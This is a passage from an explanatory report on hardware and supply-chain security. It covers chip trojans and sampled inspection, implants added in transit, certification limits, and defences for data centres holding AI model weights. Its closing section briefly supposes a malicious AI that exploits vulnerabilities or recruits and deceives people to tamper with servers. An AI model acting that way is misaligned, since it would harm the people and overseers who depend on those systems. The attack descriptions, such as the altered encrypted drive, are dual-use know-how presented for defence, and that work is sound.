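Huang's argument is strongest against an attacker who alters only some of the chips. If the change is in the masks, every chip has it, and one good inspection can reveal it. For a batch of N chips of which M are altered, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about

(1 − n/N)^M

The table applies this to a batch of 10,000 and assumes that the inspection never misses an altered chip.

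| Altered chips | Chance of finding one by destroying 100 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,588 |
| 200 | 87% | 148 |
| All 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

The third row is realistic because a mask often carries dozens of copies of a small chip, and altering one copy out of 50 would affect 2% of the batch. Imaging 148 chips like the 28-nanometre one in the red-team study, at 36 hours each, would occupy one microscope for more than seven months. In the first two rows, someone swaps a few chips to target a particular victim, and no sample of practical size will catch that.

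A larger sample also doesn't help when the images can't distinguish an altered cell from the original. If the attacker swaps a cell for one that looks identical, all 10,000 images will look right. A larger sample does help with random problems, such as dust hiding the altered cell in one chip, because the next chip will probably show it.

Flashbots proposes randomly assigning chips to inspectors and buyers, to make it harder for a manufacturer to steer an altered chip to a particular victim. This works best with inspection that leaves the chip intact. After a destructive test, it is hard to prove that the inspector's pictures came from the chip in question, so a dishonest inspector could frame an honest factory.

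Sampling may still deter attackers who would lose a lot if caught. In bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, Huang argues that a credible threat of discovery reduces the incentive to invest in trojans. Flashbots considers deterrence alone insufficient. Deterrence should work fairly well on commercial foundries, but a state that wants access to one important system may accept the risk.

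### Open designs that users can check

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (2025) that as health care, finance and government come to depend on computers, people should be able to check those computers for themselves, from the applications down to the hardware, instead of trusting a vendor. He would begin with uses where security matters more than speed.

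This is compatible with Huang's argument. An open design does not make a chip trustworthy, but an inspector needs it to know what the chip should look like. But the layout depends on the factory's process design kit, a library of cells and rules that manufacturers keep secret. Flashbots reports that the most advanced open kit was for a 130-nanometre process. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can multiply the cost by 20 and worsen speed and power use by a factor of five to ten.

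A partial solution is to publish the RTL and keep the layout closed. Huang did this with a 22-nanometre security chip, described in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*. Anyone can read and simulate every part that computes on data. The internal bus, the USB interface and the analogue circuits remain closed. Huang compares these to wires, which should deliver whatever enters them. He expects a fully open and commercially competitive alternative to take more than a decade.

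Openness has already led to some scrutiny. A reader of the Baochip article examined the published code and warned that the chip's masked encryption circuit appeared to use an old two-share scheme that glitches can defeat. Huang, who had not designed that part, thought this quite possible, and the company that supplied it has published a response. With a closed chip, an outsider would have needed measurements to find such a problem. Yet certification can penalise openness, because evaluators may give a flaw a worse score if published source code makes it easier to find.

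Opening more advanced processes would not solve the problem either, because chips get harder to inspect as their features shrink. Dorschel and colleagues found more indistinguishable cells at 28 nanometres than in the three older processes combined, and they expect the trend to continue. A designer who wants users to be able to check a chip may therefore have reason to choose an older process even when a newer one is available.

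## Implants added to boards and shipments

A chip that passes inspection still has to go onto a circuit board, and the finished machine has to travel to its owner. Anyone who handles the board or the machine along the way can add an implant, a malicious component that is not part of the design. This takes much less skill than altering a chip, and the attacker can target a single victim. Intelligence agencies also use "implant" to mean malicious firmware, which they can install while they have the machine.

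### What an added component can reach

A processor starts by fetching its first instructions from a flash chip over a few wires. A component on those wires can change bits as they pass, and so control what runs before the kernel. A leaked catalogue from the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes DEITYBOUNCE, which needed no extra component because operators rewrote the firmware of certain Dell servers, either remotely or by intercepting the shipment. The new firmware used System Management Mode to run periodically while the operating system loaded.

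Most servers also have a management controller, a small second computer that stays on when the main processor is off and often has its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, and an implant that takes it over can do the same. An implant in an expansion slot can read and write main memory by direct memory access (DMA).

Some implants don't interfere with the computation. *Interdiction in Practice* (Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues, 2019) cites leaked documents about monitor and keyboard cables with hidden radio transmitters, which can record what a user sees and types.

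A verified kernel cannot detect these implants, because it can inspect the hardware only through signals sent over the board's wires. If it reads the flash chip to check the firmware, an implant on those wires can return the original contents. A component that only listens sends no signals for the kernel to check. Malicious firmware also runs before the kernel's first verified instruction.

### Network equipment intercepted in transit

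The best evidence for such attacks is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on. It describes these operations as among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit. One beacon connected back to the NSA after several months and gave the agency a way to explore the network. A university archive's note identifies the target as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The article doesn't specify whether the beacons were chips or firmware.

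The evidence about other countries is second-hand. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reports, quoting a US intelligence wiki, that Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies by 2005 to get access to computer components. According to the same wiki, France supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. The claim about France rests on one source with indirect access.

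### An encrypted drive altered as if in transit

Swierczynski and colleagues tested how much work an interception takes, using a Kingston USB drive certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. The drive encrypts everything with AES-256 on an FPGA, which loads its circuit from a file on a flash chip each time it starts. A titanium-coated steel case and epoxy resin protect the board, but local heating removed the resin much more easily than the researchers had expected.

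The researchers rewrote the FPGA's file and the code of the drive's processor so that AES became a linear function. In simplified form, the drive then turned each block of data p into

c = Lp ⊕ k

where L is a fixed operation that the attacker knows, and k is a constant that depends on the key. Anyone who knows p and c for one block can calculate k and decrypt every other block with the same constant. The drive's encryption mode makes the constant depend on where a block is stored, so the attacker needs 32 known blocks, or 512 bytes.

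The owner would probably notice nothing, because the drive decrypts with the same altered function. The attacker must get hold of the drive again to read the encrypted data. Once somebody has reverse-engineered the model, altering a drive takes about a day. Huang's advice to check an FPGA's configuration file does not help the owner of a sealed drive. A computer with verified encryption software could still keep its files secret by encrypting them before they reach the drive.

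### The exploding pagers

In September 2024, thousands of pagers and then walkie-talkies belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded over two days, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. Nobody disputes that the hardware had been altered. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons (2025)* describes how the attackers set up several layers of false suppliers, and says production probably took place at an undisclosed site.

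In this case the attackers controlled the supply, so they did not need to intercept a genuine shipment. The packaging could be intact, and comparing units would have shown no difference if all of them held explosives. A proof about a pager's software does not establish what is inside its battery.

### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on server motherboards made for the US company Supermicro. The boards had supposedly reached about 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources.

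Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story. According to The Intercept, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt those denials, and two people Bloomberg had quoted by name said they were sceptical. Krebs (2018), a security journalist, found no corroborating accounts at the time. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

Bloomberg published a second report in 2021. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes its claim that 14 former law-enforcement and intelligence officials knew of federal scrutiny of Supermicro's products. According to the report, this scrutiny included an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of the company's workers. Supermicro rejected this report as well. The investigation, even if it took place, would not show that anyone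 had found a malicious chip.

The attack described in Bloomberg's 2018 story is plausible. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the story, told The Intercept that an attack as described "would have worked". *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier, 2018) gives the main reason to doubt the story, which is that if somebody had put chips on boards en masse, a photograph would have appeared by then. Schneier adds that there are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. The lack of a photograph is stronger evidence now, since eight years have passed and nobody has produced a board. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim about five servers bound for one ministry.

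Some cases could still have been kept secret or gone undetected. In a 2009 estimate that The Intercept published, US intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably.

### Undocumented radios in power inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. In May 2025, a Reuters story carried by TechCentral reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall a utility puts around its inverters.

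The story about a backdoor in Chinese power inverters relied on two unnamed people, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were involved. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo".

The US Department of Energy then had its laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that two differed from their documentation, but that the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless. Documentation often lists only the communication features that the maker has activated, so a radio may be unlisted for innocent reasons. A Danish trade group had also reported unlisted components in imported energy equipment, but later ruled out any link with the inverters. Groom, writing for Reuters, notes that the department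 shared its report with parts of the energy industry but did not publish it.

The inspection covered only 30 inverters, too few to rule out malicious radios in others. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, where an industry group links more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity to Chinese-made inverters. An attacker would therefore need to control at most about 2% of that capacity. If 2% of all inverters contained a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would miss them all 55% of the time. The inspection is good evidence that such radios are not common, but only weak evidence against a targeted operation.

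An attacker may not need a hidden radio. Manufacturers build inverters to accept remote updates and maintenance, so anyone who controls that service can often switch the inverters off through a documented connection.

### What each defence would miss

In **measured boot**, each piece of startup code hashes the next piece and stores the hash in a security chip before running that piece. The chip signs the record, and a remote party compares it with the expected values. This should expose rewritten firmware such as DEITYBOUNCE, as long as the attacker can't change the code that records the first hash. It would miss an implant on the wires between the processor and a separate security chip, because the implant could substitute the hash of the original firmware. It would also miss a transmitter in a keyboard cable.

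**Component attestation** requires each part of the machine to prove its identity with a secret key. *PA-Boot (2022)* applies this to boards with several processors, where a substituted processor, or an extra chip on the channel between processors, could bypass secure boot. The processors authenticate each other using a formally verified protocol. Attestation misses a chip that only listens, because that chip never has to provide a signature and the genuine parts still pass their checks. It also fails if someone has copied a key. Flashbots notes that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing, and that a manufacturer who loads the key from outside can keep a copy. A chip that generates its own key after delivery avoids this.

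**Memory-access control** uses the IOMMU to restrict DMA. It can stop an implanted card from reading the kernel's memory if software configures the IOMMU before the card becomes active. It does not stop firmware implants or interposers on the memory bus, because their accesses do not pass through the IOMMU. An implant inside a network card can also still read and alter the traffic the card legitimately handles. On seL4, a system that relies on the IOMMU also relies on unproved code.

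**Board inspection** compares a board with its design files or with a trusted sample. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space (2023)* recommends keeping the design files so that a computer can compare photographs of the board with them. X-rays also show the inner layers and anything hidden under another component. *PDNPulse (2022)* instead looks for electrical changes in the board's power distribution network. Visual and X-ray comparison would miss rewritten firmware, including the attack on the Kingston drive, a replacement chip that looks like the original, and any implant already in the design files or trusted sample. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking (2020)* addresses this last case by providing sample malicious circuits for boards whose design is untrusted.

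**Tamper-evident packaging** protects a machine only after it is sealed, so it can't reveal anything added at the factory. Skilled attackers can also replace the seal. According to the journalist Glenn Greenwald, quoted in Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, the NSA repacked intercepted devices "with a factory seal".

**Random purchase** means buying an ordinary unit from stock without revealing who it is for. It defeats interception aimed at one customer, but does not protect against an implant in every unit. Combining it with destructive inspection removes much of this weakness. An attacker would have to alter half the stock to have an even chance of reaching an anonymous buyer of one unit. Taking apart five other units at random would then reveal the implant 97% of the time, if the inspectors can recognise it.

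### Import rules

In the United States, most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC won't authorise equipment on its Covered List, which Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes as an effective import ban. The list used to name companies, but since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made products.

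| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | First entries name equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua |
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical parts join the list; a ban begins on new devices with radio modules from named companies |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers join the list |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made inverters and advanced robots join the list |
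| October 2026 | A ban begins on new devices with certain logic-bearing components, such as chips, from named companies |

The FCC announced the inverter entry in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). Its stated reasons are that foreign firms could use the inverters' remote connections to turn them off or collect data. These reasons do not depend on hidden hardware, so the Department of Energy's findings do not contradict them.

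Three weeks later, FCC (2026) narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the grid and have, or can accept, a wired or wireless communication component. An inverter does not count as foreign if it qualifies for a US manufacturing tax credit, or if it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of its component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can approve other models.

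A July 2026 order introduced the rule on components from named companies. The FCC will not authorise a device containing a company's logic-bearing component if it would refuse the same device made by that company. According to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the FCC first used the rule in October, against two products with components from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Wiley adds that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban.

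These rules reduce dependence on particular suppliers, but they are a weak defence against implants. They do not apply to equipment already in use, and the FCC still allows shops to import and sell models it approved earlier. A cellular radio is a small part of an inverter's cost, so an inverter that counts as domestic could contain a foreign radio from a company that is not on the list.

The European Union's restriction is narrower. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* reports that in 2026 the EU stopped funding energy projects that use Chinese-made inverters. Projects without EU money can still use them.

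Rules about where equipment is made also do not cover what happens to it after it leaves the factory. The routers and servers in Greenwald's account were US exports, so a foreign customer who chose them to avoid Chinese suppliers could still have received a device with an implant.

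## Choosing defences for a given system

No machine has a defence against every hardware attack, but no machine faces every attack either. Four steps narrow the list:

1. List everything the software proof assumes about the hardware.
2. For each assumption, work out who could break it, and strike out attackers who lack the access they would need.
3. Pick a remedy for each assumption that somebody can still break.
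4. Write down what the remedies leave open.

The fourth step matters because somebody has to accept the remaining risk. The US standard FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (NIST, 2019), requires the operator of a cryptographic device to make sure that somebody does.

Suppose three organisations run the same verified software. One rents part of a cloud server, one issues a signing device that an attacker may get hold of, and one guards a data centre that holds valuable AI model weights. The table shows who is left after step 2.

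| Assumption | Shared cloud server | Signing device | Guarded data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory keeps what software wrote | Other customers, provider | Thief, if the memory is a separate chip | Insiders, hostile code inside |
| Timing reveals no secrets | Other customers | Anyone who can send it requests | Hostile code inside |
| The processor obeys its instruction set | Other customers | Thief, but only through the device's inputs | Hostile code inside |
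| Emissions reveal no secrets | Provider | Thief | Insiders, malware with a receiver nearby |
| Voltage and clock stay in range | Provider | Thief | Insiders |
| Attached devices behave | Provider, customers sharing a GPU | Nobody, if it has none | Makers of accelerators and network cards |
| Board and firmware are genuine | Provider, earlier customers, couriers | Couriers | Couriers, suppliers |
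| The chip matches its design | Chip makers | Chip makers | Chip makers |

### A shared cloud server

Other customers' code accounts for most of the first column. Renting the whole machine is simpler than dealing with each attack separately, by asking for memory with a stated Rowhammer threshold and turning on the slower Spectre barriers. It also protects against attacks of this kind that nobody has published yet, because it doesn't matter how a branch predictor works if nobody hostile shares it. But it is more expensive. For example, a customer who needs an eighth of a server might pay eight times as much.

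The customer must then keep untrusted scripts and plug-ins off the machine, or the same attacks become possible again. An earlier customer may have left malicious firmware, so the provider should reinstall the firmware before each handover. Attacks over the network, such as Hertzbleed, also remain possible unless the provider holds the clock frequency constant.

No remedy on this server removes the need to trust the provider. Trusted execution environments were supposed to, but cheap interposers defeat them. The entry for step 4 should therefore state plainly that the provider's technicians, and anyone who can compel them, may be able to read this system's memory, and that attestation does not rule this out.

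### A signing device that an attacker may hold

A signing device runs only its own software, so Spectre and Rowhammer are largely irrelevant. The threats to consider are power analysis, fault injection and direct reading of the chip. To defend against them, the chip can mask its secrets, keep its memory off external wires and check every signature before releasing it.

Tamper response adds protection without requiring any proof about the chip. Typically, a fine conducting mesh surrounds the electronics, and a battery-powered circuit erases the keys if anything cuts the mesh. According to DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 Levels Explained*, the top level of this older US standard requires that the enclosure have a very high probability of detecting penetration from any direction, and that the device then immediately erase all unencrypted keys. The device must also either detect abnormal voltage and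 temperature or pass rigorous tests under those conditions.

Tamper-triggered key erasure needs power, so a flat battery can disable it unless the device treats a low battery as an attack. An attacker who picks up the device's emissions with an antenna outside the enclosure won't trigger erasure, because they don't cut into the enclosure. A false alarm destroys the key, so the owner needs a backup, and a careless backup may be easier to steal than the device.

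The device can also count alarms and erase its keys after, say, ten. In the earlier illustration, a pair of faults defeats a doubled check once in a million attempts. If every failed attempt raises an alarm, this limit gives a thief at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. However, an attacker may also target the counter. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), an EU guide to scoring attacks, warns that a voltage glitch during a counter update may let an attacker roll the counter back.

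Owners can also make a stolen key less useful. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys, which the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If a card instead holds keys that the whole system shares, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A signing device should hold only its own keys, and they should be quick to revoke. A skilled laboratory may still extract one device's key, and revocation doesn't help if nobody notices the theft.

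### What a certificate is worth

Few buyers can test a secure chip themselves, so they rely on certificates. Common Criteria evaluations rate a chip by the effort needed for the easiest attack that works. Evaluators award points separately for finding the attack and for repeating it on another unit. Thiebeauld (2015) scores an example attack that extracts an AES key by power analysis, using points that match ENISA's current table.

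| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples of the chip | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26, which puts this chip in the moderate band (25 to 30). A chip whose easiest attack scores 31 or more resists attackers with "high" potential. The bands below moderate are enhanced-basic (21 to 24) and basic (16 to 20), and a chip that scores below 16 gets no rating. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists the same bands and notes that the general Common Criteria method does not separate the two phases, so smartcard scores cannot be compared with scores for other products.

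A score measures effort, not the chance of a breach, and it depends on more than the circuit. Six of the 26 points are for obtaining closely guarded design information. If the maker published the design and nothing else changed, the same leak would score 20, which is only "basic". If every unit held the same key, repeating the attack would earn no points under ENISA's rules, and the score would fall from 26 to 17. Once somebody publishes a script, the next attacker's effort is only the 9 points in the right-hand column.

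The limit on testing time also explains how certified chips can have serious flaws. ENISA expects tests of a new chip to take about three person-months, while Roche's EUCLEAK project took two years, with pauses. His equipment cost about €10,000, on the border between ENISA's "standard" and "specialised" price bands. A certificate at the highest level means that a competent laboratory with inside information, working for about three person-months, found no attack easy enough to disqualify the chip. Evaluators also audit the sites that develop and produce the chip, including the mask maker's, but a site audit does not include inspecting the silicon.

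Under FIPS 140-3, accredited laboratories check a device against fixed requirements in eleven areas, at one of four security levels. The standard is designed for threats from hackers, political activists and economic competitors. Conformance "is not sufficient to ensure" that a device is secure, according to the standard. The Kingston drive that researchers modified to simulate tampering in transit had a certificate under the previous version, FIPS 140-2.

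Side-channel testing belongs to Levels 3 and 4, where Saarinen expects laboratories to use the methods in ISO 17825. ISO (2024) describes these tests as repeatable and of moderate cost. Their repeatability makes results comparable between laboratories, but an attacker can try methods that the standard doesn't include.

### Voting among suppliers

Neither certificates nor guards protect against the chip makers, the last row of the first table. One remedy is to buy chips from three suppliers, run the same program on all of them, and have a simple circuit output any answer that at least two chips produce. The circuit can be small enough to verify and to make in an old, trusted factory. The software needs a proof for each type of processor.

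Suppose each chip is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, and that compromised chips all give the same wrong answer. There are three ways to pick two compromised chips, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are compromised with probability p³. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For an illustrative p of 1%, this is 0.0298%, or about 1 in 3,400. A single chip would be about 34 times as likely to give a wrong answer.

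Independence does all the work here. Let q be the chance that something the chips share, such as a bought-in design block or a factory, is compromised, and let r be each chip's chance of compromise from its own separate causes. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

q + (1 − q)(3r² − 2r³)

The next table keeps each chip's total risk at 1% and moves part of it into the shared component. These figures are illustrative too.

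| Chance that the shared part is compromised | Chance of a wrong majority | Improvement over one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 34 times |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 8 times |
| 0.5% | 0.51% | 2 times |
| 1% | 1% | None |

A shared part that carries only a tenth of the risk removes three quarters of the benefit of using three suppliers. Only two of the three chips need to share it, because two make a majority. Before paying for three suppliers, a buyer should therefore ask each one who designed its memory controller, who made its masks and which factory it uses.

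Voting among three chips protects integrity but not secrecy, because all three process the data and any one of them can leak it. If each chip has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 2.97%, almost three times the risk with a single chip.

### Splitting a secret between machines

For secrecy, no single machine should hold the whole secret. The simplest method splits the key into two shares, as masking does inside a chip, and gives one to each of two machines. An attacker needs both shares, so if each machine has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the key. However, the owner loses the key if either machine fails.

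A two-out-of-three scheme avoids this. To split the number 7, the owner picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line 7 + 4x. The three machines get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7. Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single point reveals nothing. The attacker again needs two machines out of three, so the voting formula applies, with the same caveat about shared parts.

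Machines that each hold part of a key can also sign a message jointly without ever assembling the key. The cloud customer could split a signing key across three providers so that no single provider's staff could steal it. General computation on split data is far slower, so the method suits keys better than model weights.

### A guarded data centre holding model weights

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about protecting the weights of advanced AI models from theft. Its 2024 report defines five security levels according to the attackers each level should stop.

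| Level | Should stop | Examples of hardware and physical measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Processors that check their startup code | |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded buildings, hardware login keys | |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, sweeps for unauthorised devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, basic protection from eavesdropping | 4 |
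| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, formal verification of key hardware, very few hardware suppliers | 8 |

RAND counted nine categories of ways to steal model weights, containing 38 methods in total. Verified software mainly addresses one category, running unauthorised code, and RAND warns that extra investment there does not make up for gaps in physical security. In 2024 RAND considered SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible". Its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, a level that is not meant to stop states.

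*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force, is the most detailed later version of SL5. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In July, NIST (2026) included this draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and its own work in the programme of a workshop on AI data centres.

Several of the draft's remedies don't require proving anything about the processors. Guards, entry locks and a two-person rule stop most attackers who would need physical access to the machines. The machines that hold the weights have no connection to outside networks and run only signed code, so a hostile program has little chance to try Rowhammer or Spectre.

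Shielded racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts the field strength by a factor of 100,000. The number of traces needed for a power-analysis attack grows with the square of that factor. For example, if an attack takes 100,000 traces without the shield, it would take 10^15 from outside it, and collecting them at a million traces per second would take 32 years.

The most useful remedy is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the system. If a model's weights were 2 terabytes and the cap were 1 megabit per second, copying them would take 185 days, even if nobody noticed and the attacker had the whole link. The same cap would allow about 20,000 words of text per second. It works the same way whether the thief used a processor bug, a trojan or a bribed engineer. Unlike an AI accelerator, the limiter is also small enough for the formal hardware verification that RAND asks for.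 RAND's experts were divided about such limits, and some said they would severely harm legitimate use.

A cap protects only large secrets, since a 32-byte key would pass through this one in less than a millisecond. The methods behind a model are small too, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. It proposes a separate set of five levels for these methods.

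For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryptors from different suppliers in series, following the NSA's "Rule of Two". Unlike voting, this protects secrecy, because an attacker has to break both encryptors. But the draft counts suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors, so both could contain the same chip. RAND's count of layers should be checked for the same problem, since eight layers that depend on one model of processor are not independent.

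The accelerators are the hardest part to defend. Thiergart and colleagues want them to resist tampering, possibly by erasing their data, and want buyers to test a sample before accepting a delivery. They add that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory. Sample tests show whether the security features work, but would probably miss a trojan with a rare trigger. Voting is hardly practical, because it would triple the hardware and because one company, TSMC, manufactures most leading accelerators.

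Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a compromised management controller can cause problems across a whole cluster, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that AI data centres still depend on some parts made in China.

An honest entry for step 4 would therefore include at least these items:

- A malicious accelerator could sabotage training without sending anything out, so the cap on outgoing data would not help.
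- Insiders with approved access could still carry out keys and methods.
- Accelerators that meet the draft's requirements may not be available in time. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with whether even two encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state.

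## How far capable AI could narrow the gap

Defenders now have to leave some gaps open because closing them would take too much labour. Verifying a commercial processor, for example, would take more expert work than anyone has been able to pay for. Capable AI could do that work, though it could also help attackers. If defenders get such AI first and can trust it, they might use the head start to harden computers so well that hostile AI could not break in later, or they might find that hardware limits how secure computers can be.

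### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the most ambitious answer in *Provably safe systems*. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and they cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and the specification. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove something false. Where no proof of safety exists, they think a malicious AI will very likely find the vulnerabilities.

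Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to machines through "provably compliant hardware", which checks that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. A graphics processor of this kind would run only programs that come with a proof that they obey its rules. They compare running a forbidden program to building a perpetual motion machine, and in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the aim is to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". People would still decide what the specifications should require, with help from AI. The first systems to protect would be nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

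Tamper detection is part of the same programme. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* describes sensors guaranteed to detect tampering with such hardware and erase its private keys. Today's certified enclosures offer only a very high probability of detection.

The comparison with physics is too strong for any device that exists now. The checker inside the graphics processor would be a circuit, and although a theorem can establish that the circuit's design rejects every program without a valid proof, a well-timed voltage glitch might still let one through. The glitch would violate the circuit's specification but no law of physics. To rule it out, the proof would have to use a model of the chip that includes voltage, and somebody would have to show that the model is true of that particular chip.

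### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong proofs about the physical world will not come in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and he thinks physics, chemistry and biology do not supply such rules for real objects. Engineers' models of bridges and aircraft give estimates rather than guarantees.

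Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer, let alone the landing itself. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that puts software at roughly 20% of the total failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

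Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For a chip, these include the transistors and wires the factory actually made, so his objection raises the problem of inspecting finished silicon. He also doubts that advances in AI will improve these models much until it is too late.

Omohundro replied that nobody has to verify an arbitrary system, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. People trust millions of bridges built with tested rules, material data and known limits. A proof assistant could check that a new bridge follows those rules, and chip designers have their own rules. He also argued that physicists already know the laws governing matter at the energies found in ordinary devices. He accepted that defending against physical attacks would take proofs beyond today's common practice, and that older systems would be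 vulnerable during the transition.

A chip is a better candidate for such proofs than most of Dickson's other examples, which include viruses in the human body and misinformation, because its makers work hard to make it predictable. But unlike a bridge, a memory chip faces Rowhammer attackers, who search for an access pattern that its design rules overlooked. The bit flips they cause follow physical laws, but designers still cannot derive the threshold for those flips from theory.

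Omohundro is right that engineers can prove more about hardware than they usually do. They have proved theorems about timing, power and faults by adding each of these to the model. But they haven't shown that any model contains everything an attacker could use, and knowing the fundamental laws of physics is not enough to show this.

### Moving the difficulty into the model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One proposal for safe AI combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that uses both to prove the AI safe. He replies that this has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be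 a problem.

He wants formal verification to be one of a portfolio of methods, and he broadly supports using AI to write verified software. He objects to proposals that promise too much, such as requiring machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) takes the opposite view. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, expects people will eventually be able to build human-auditable models that capture the relevant physical phenomena, and it wants work on them to begin now.

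For computers, moving the difficulty has already been worth the effort, because an evaluator of seL4 can examine a short list of assumptions instead of the code. A leakage contract offers a similar shortcut for timing. The list of assumptions is also a good starting point for the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers. But he is right that checking the model against the machine takes measurement and judgement. AI can propose effects that the model omits and run experiments to look for them, but finding no more would not prove that none exist.

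### Settling for a lower ceiling

Defenders may not need proofs about every physical effect, because physical attacks are harder to scale than network attacks. An AI that breaks into servers over a network can attack a million of them with copies of one program. If it needs somebody to open each server, it has to recruit or deceive people, or control robots, and it risks discovery every time. A hundred accomplices who each tampered with two servers a day would need 20 years of working days to reach a million.

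On one view, defenders could stop most large-scale attacks by closing the flaws that software can exploit, and rely on guards and locks for the rest. Intel and AMD already work from a version of this view when they exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Omohundro also accepts that proofs about software are enough against an adversary who can use only a machine's intended digital channels.

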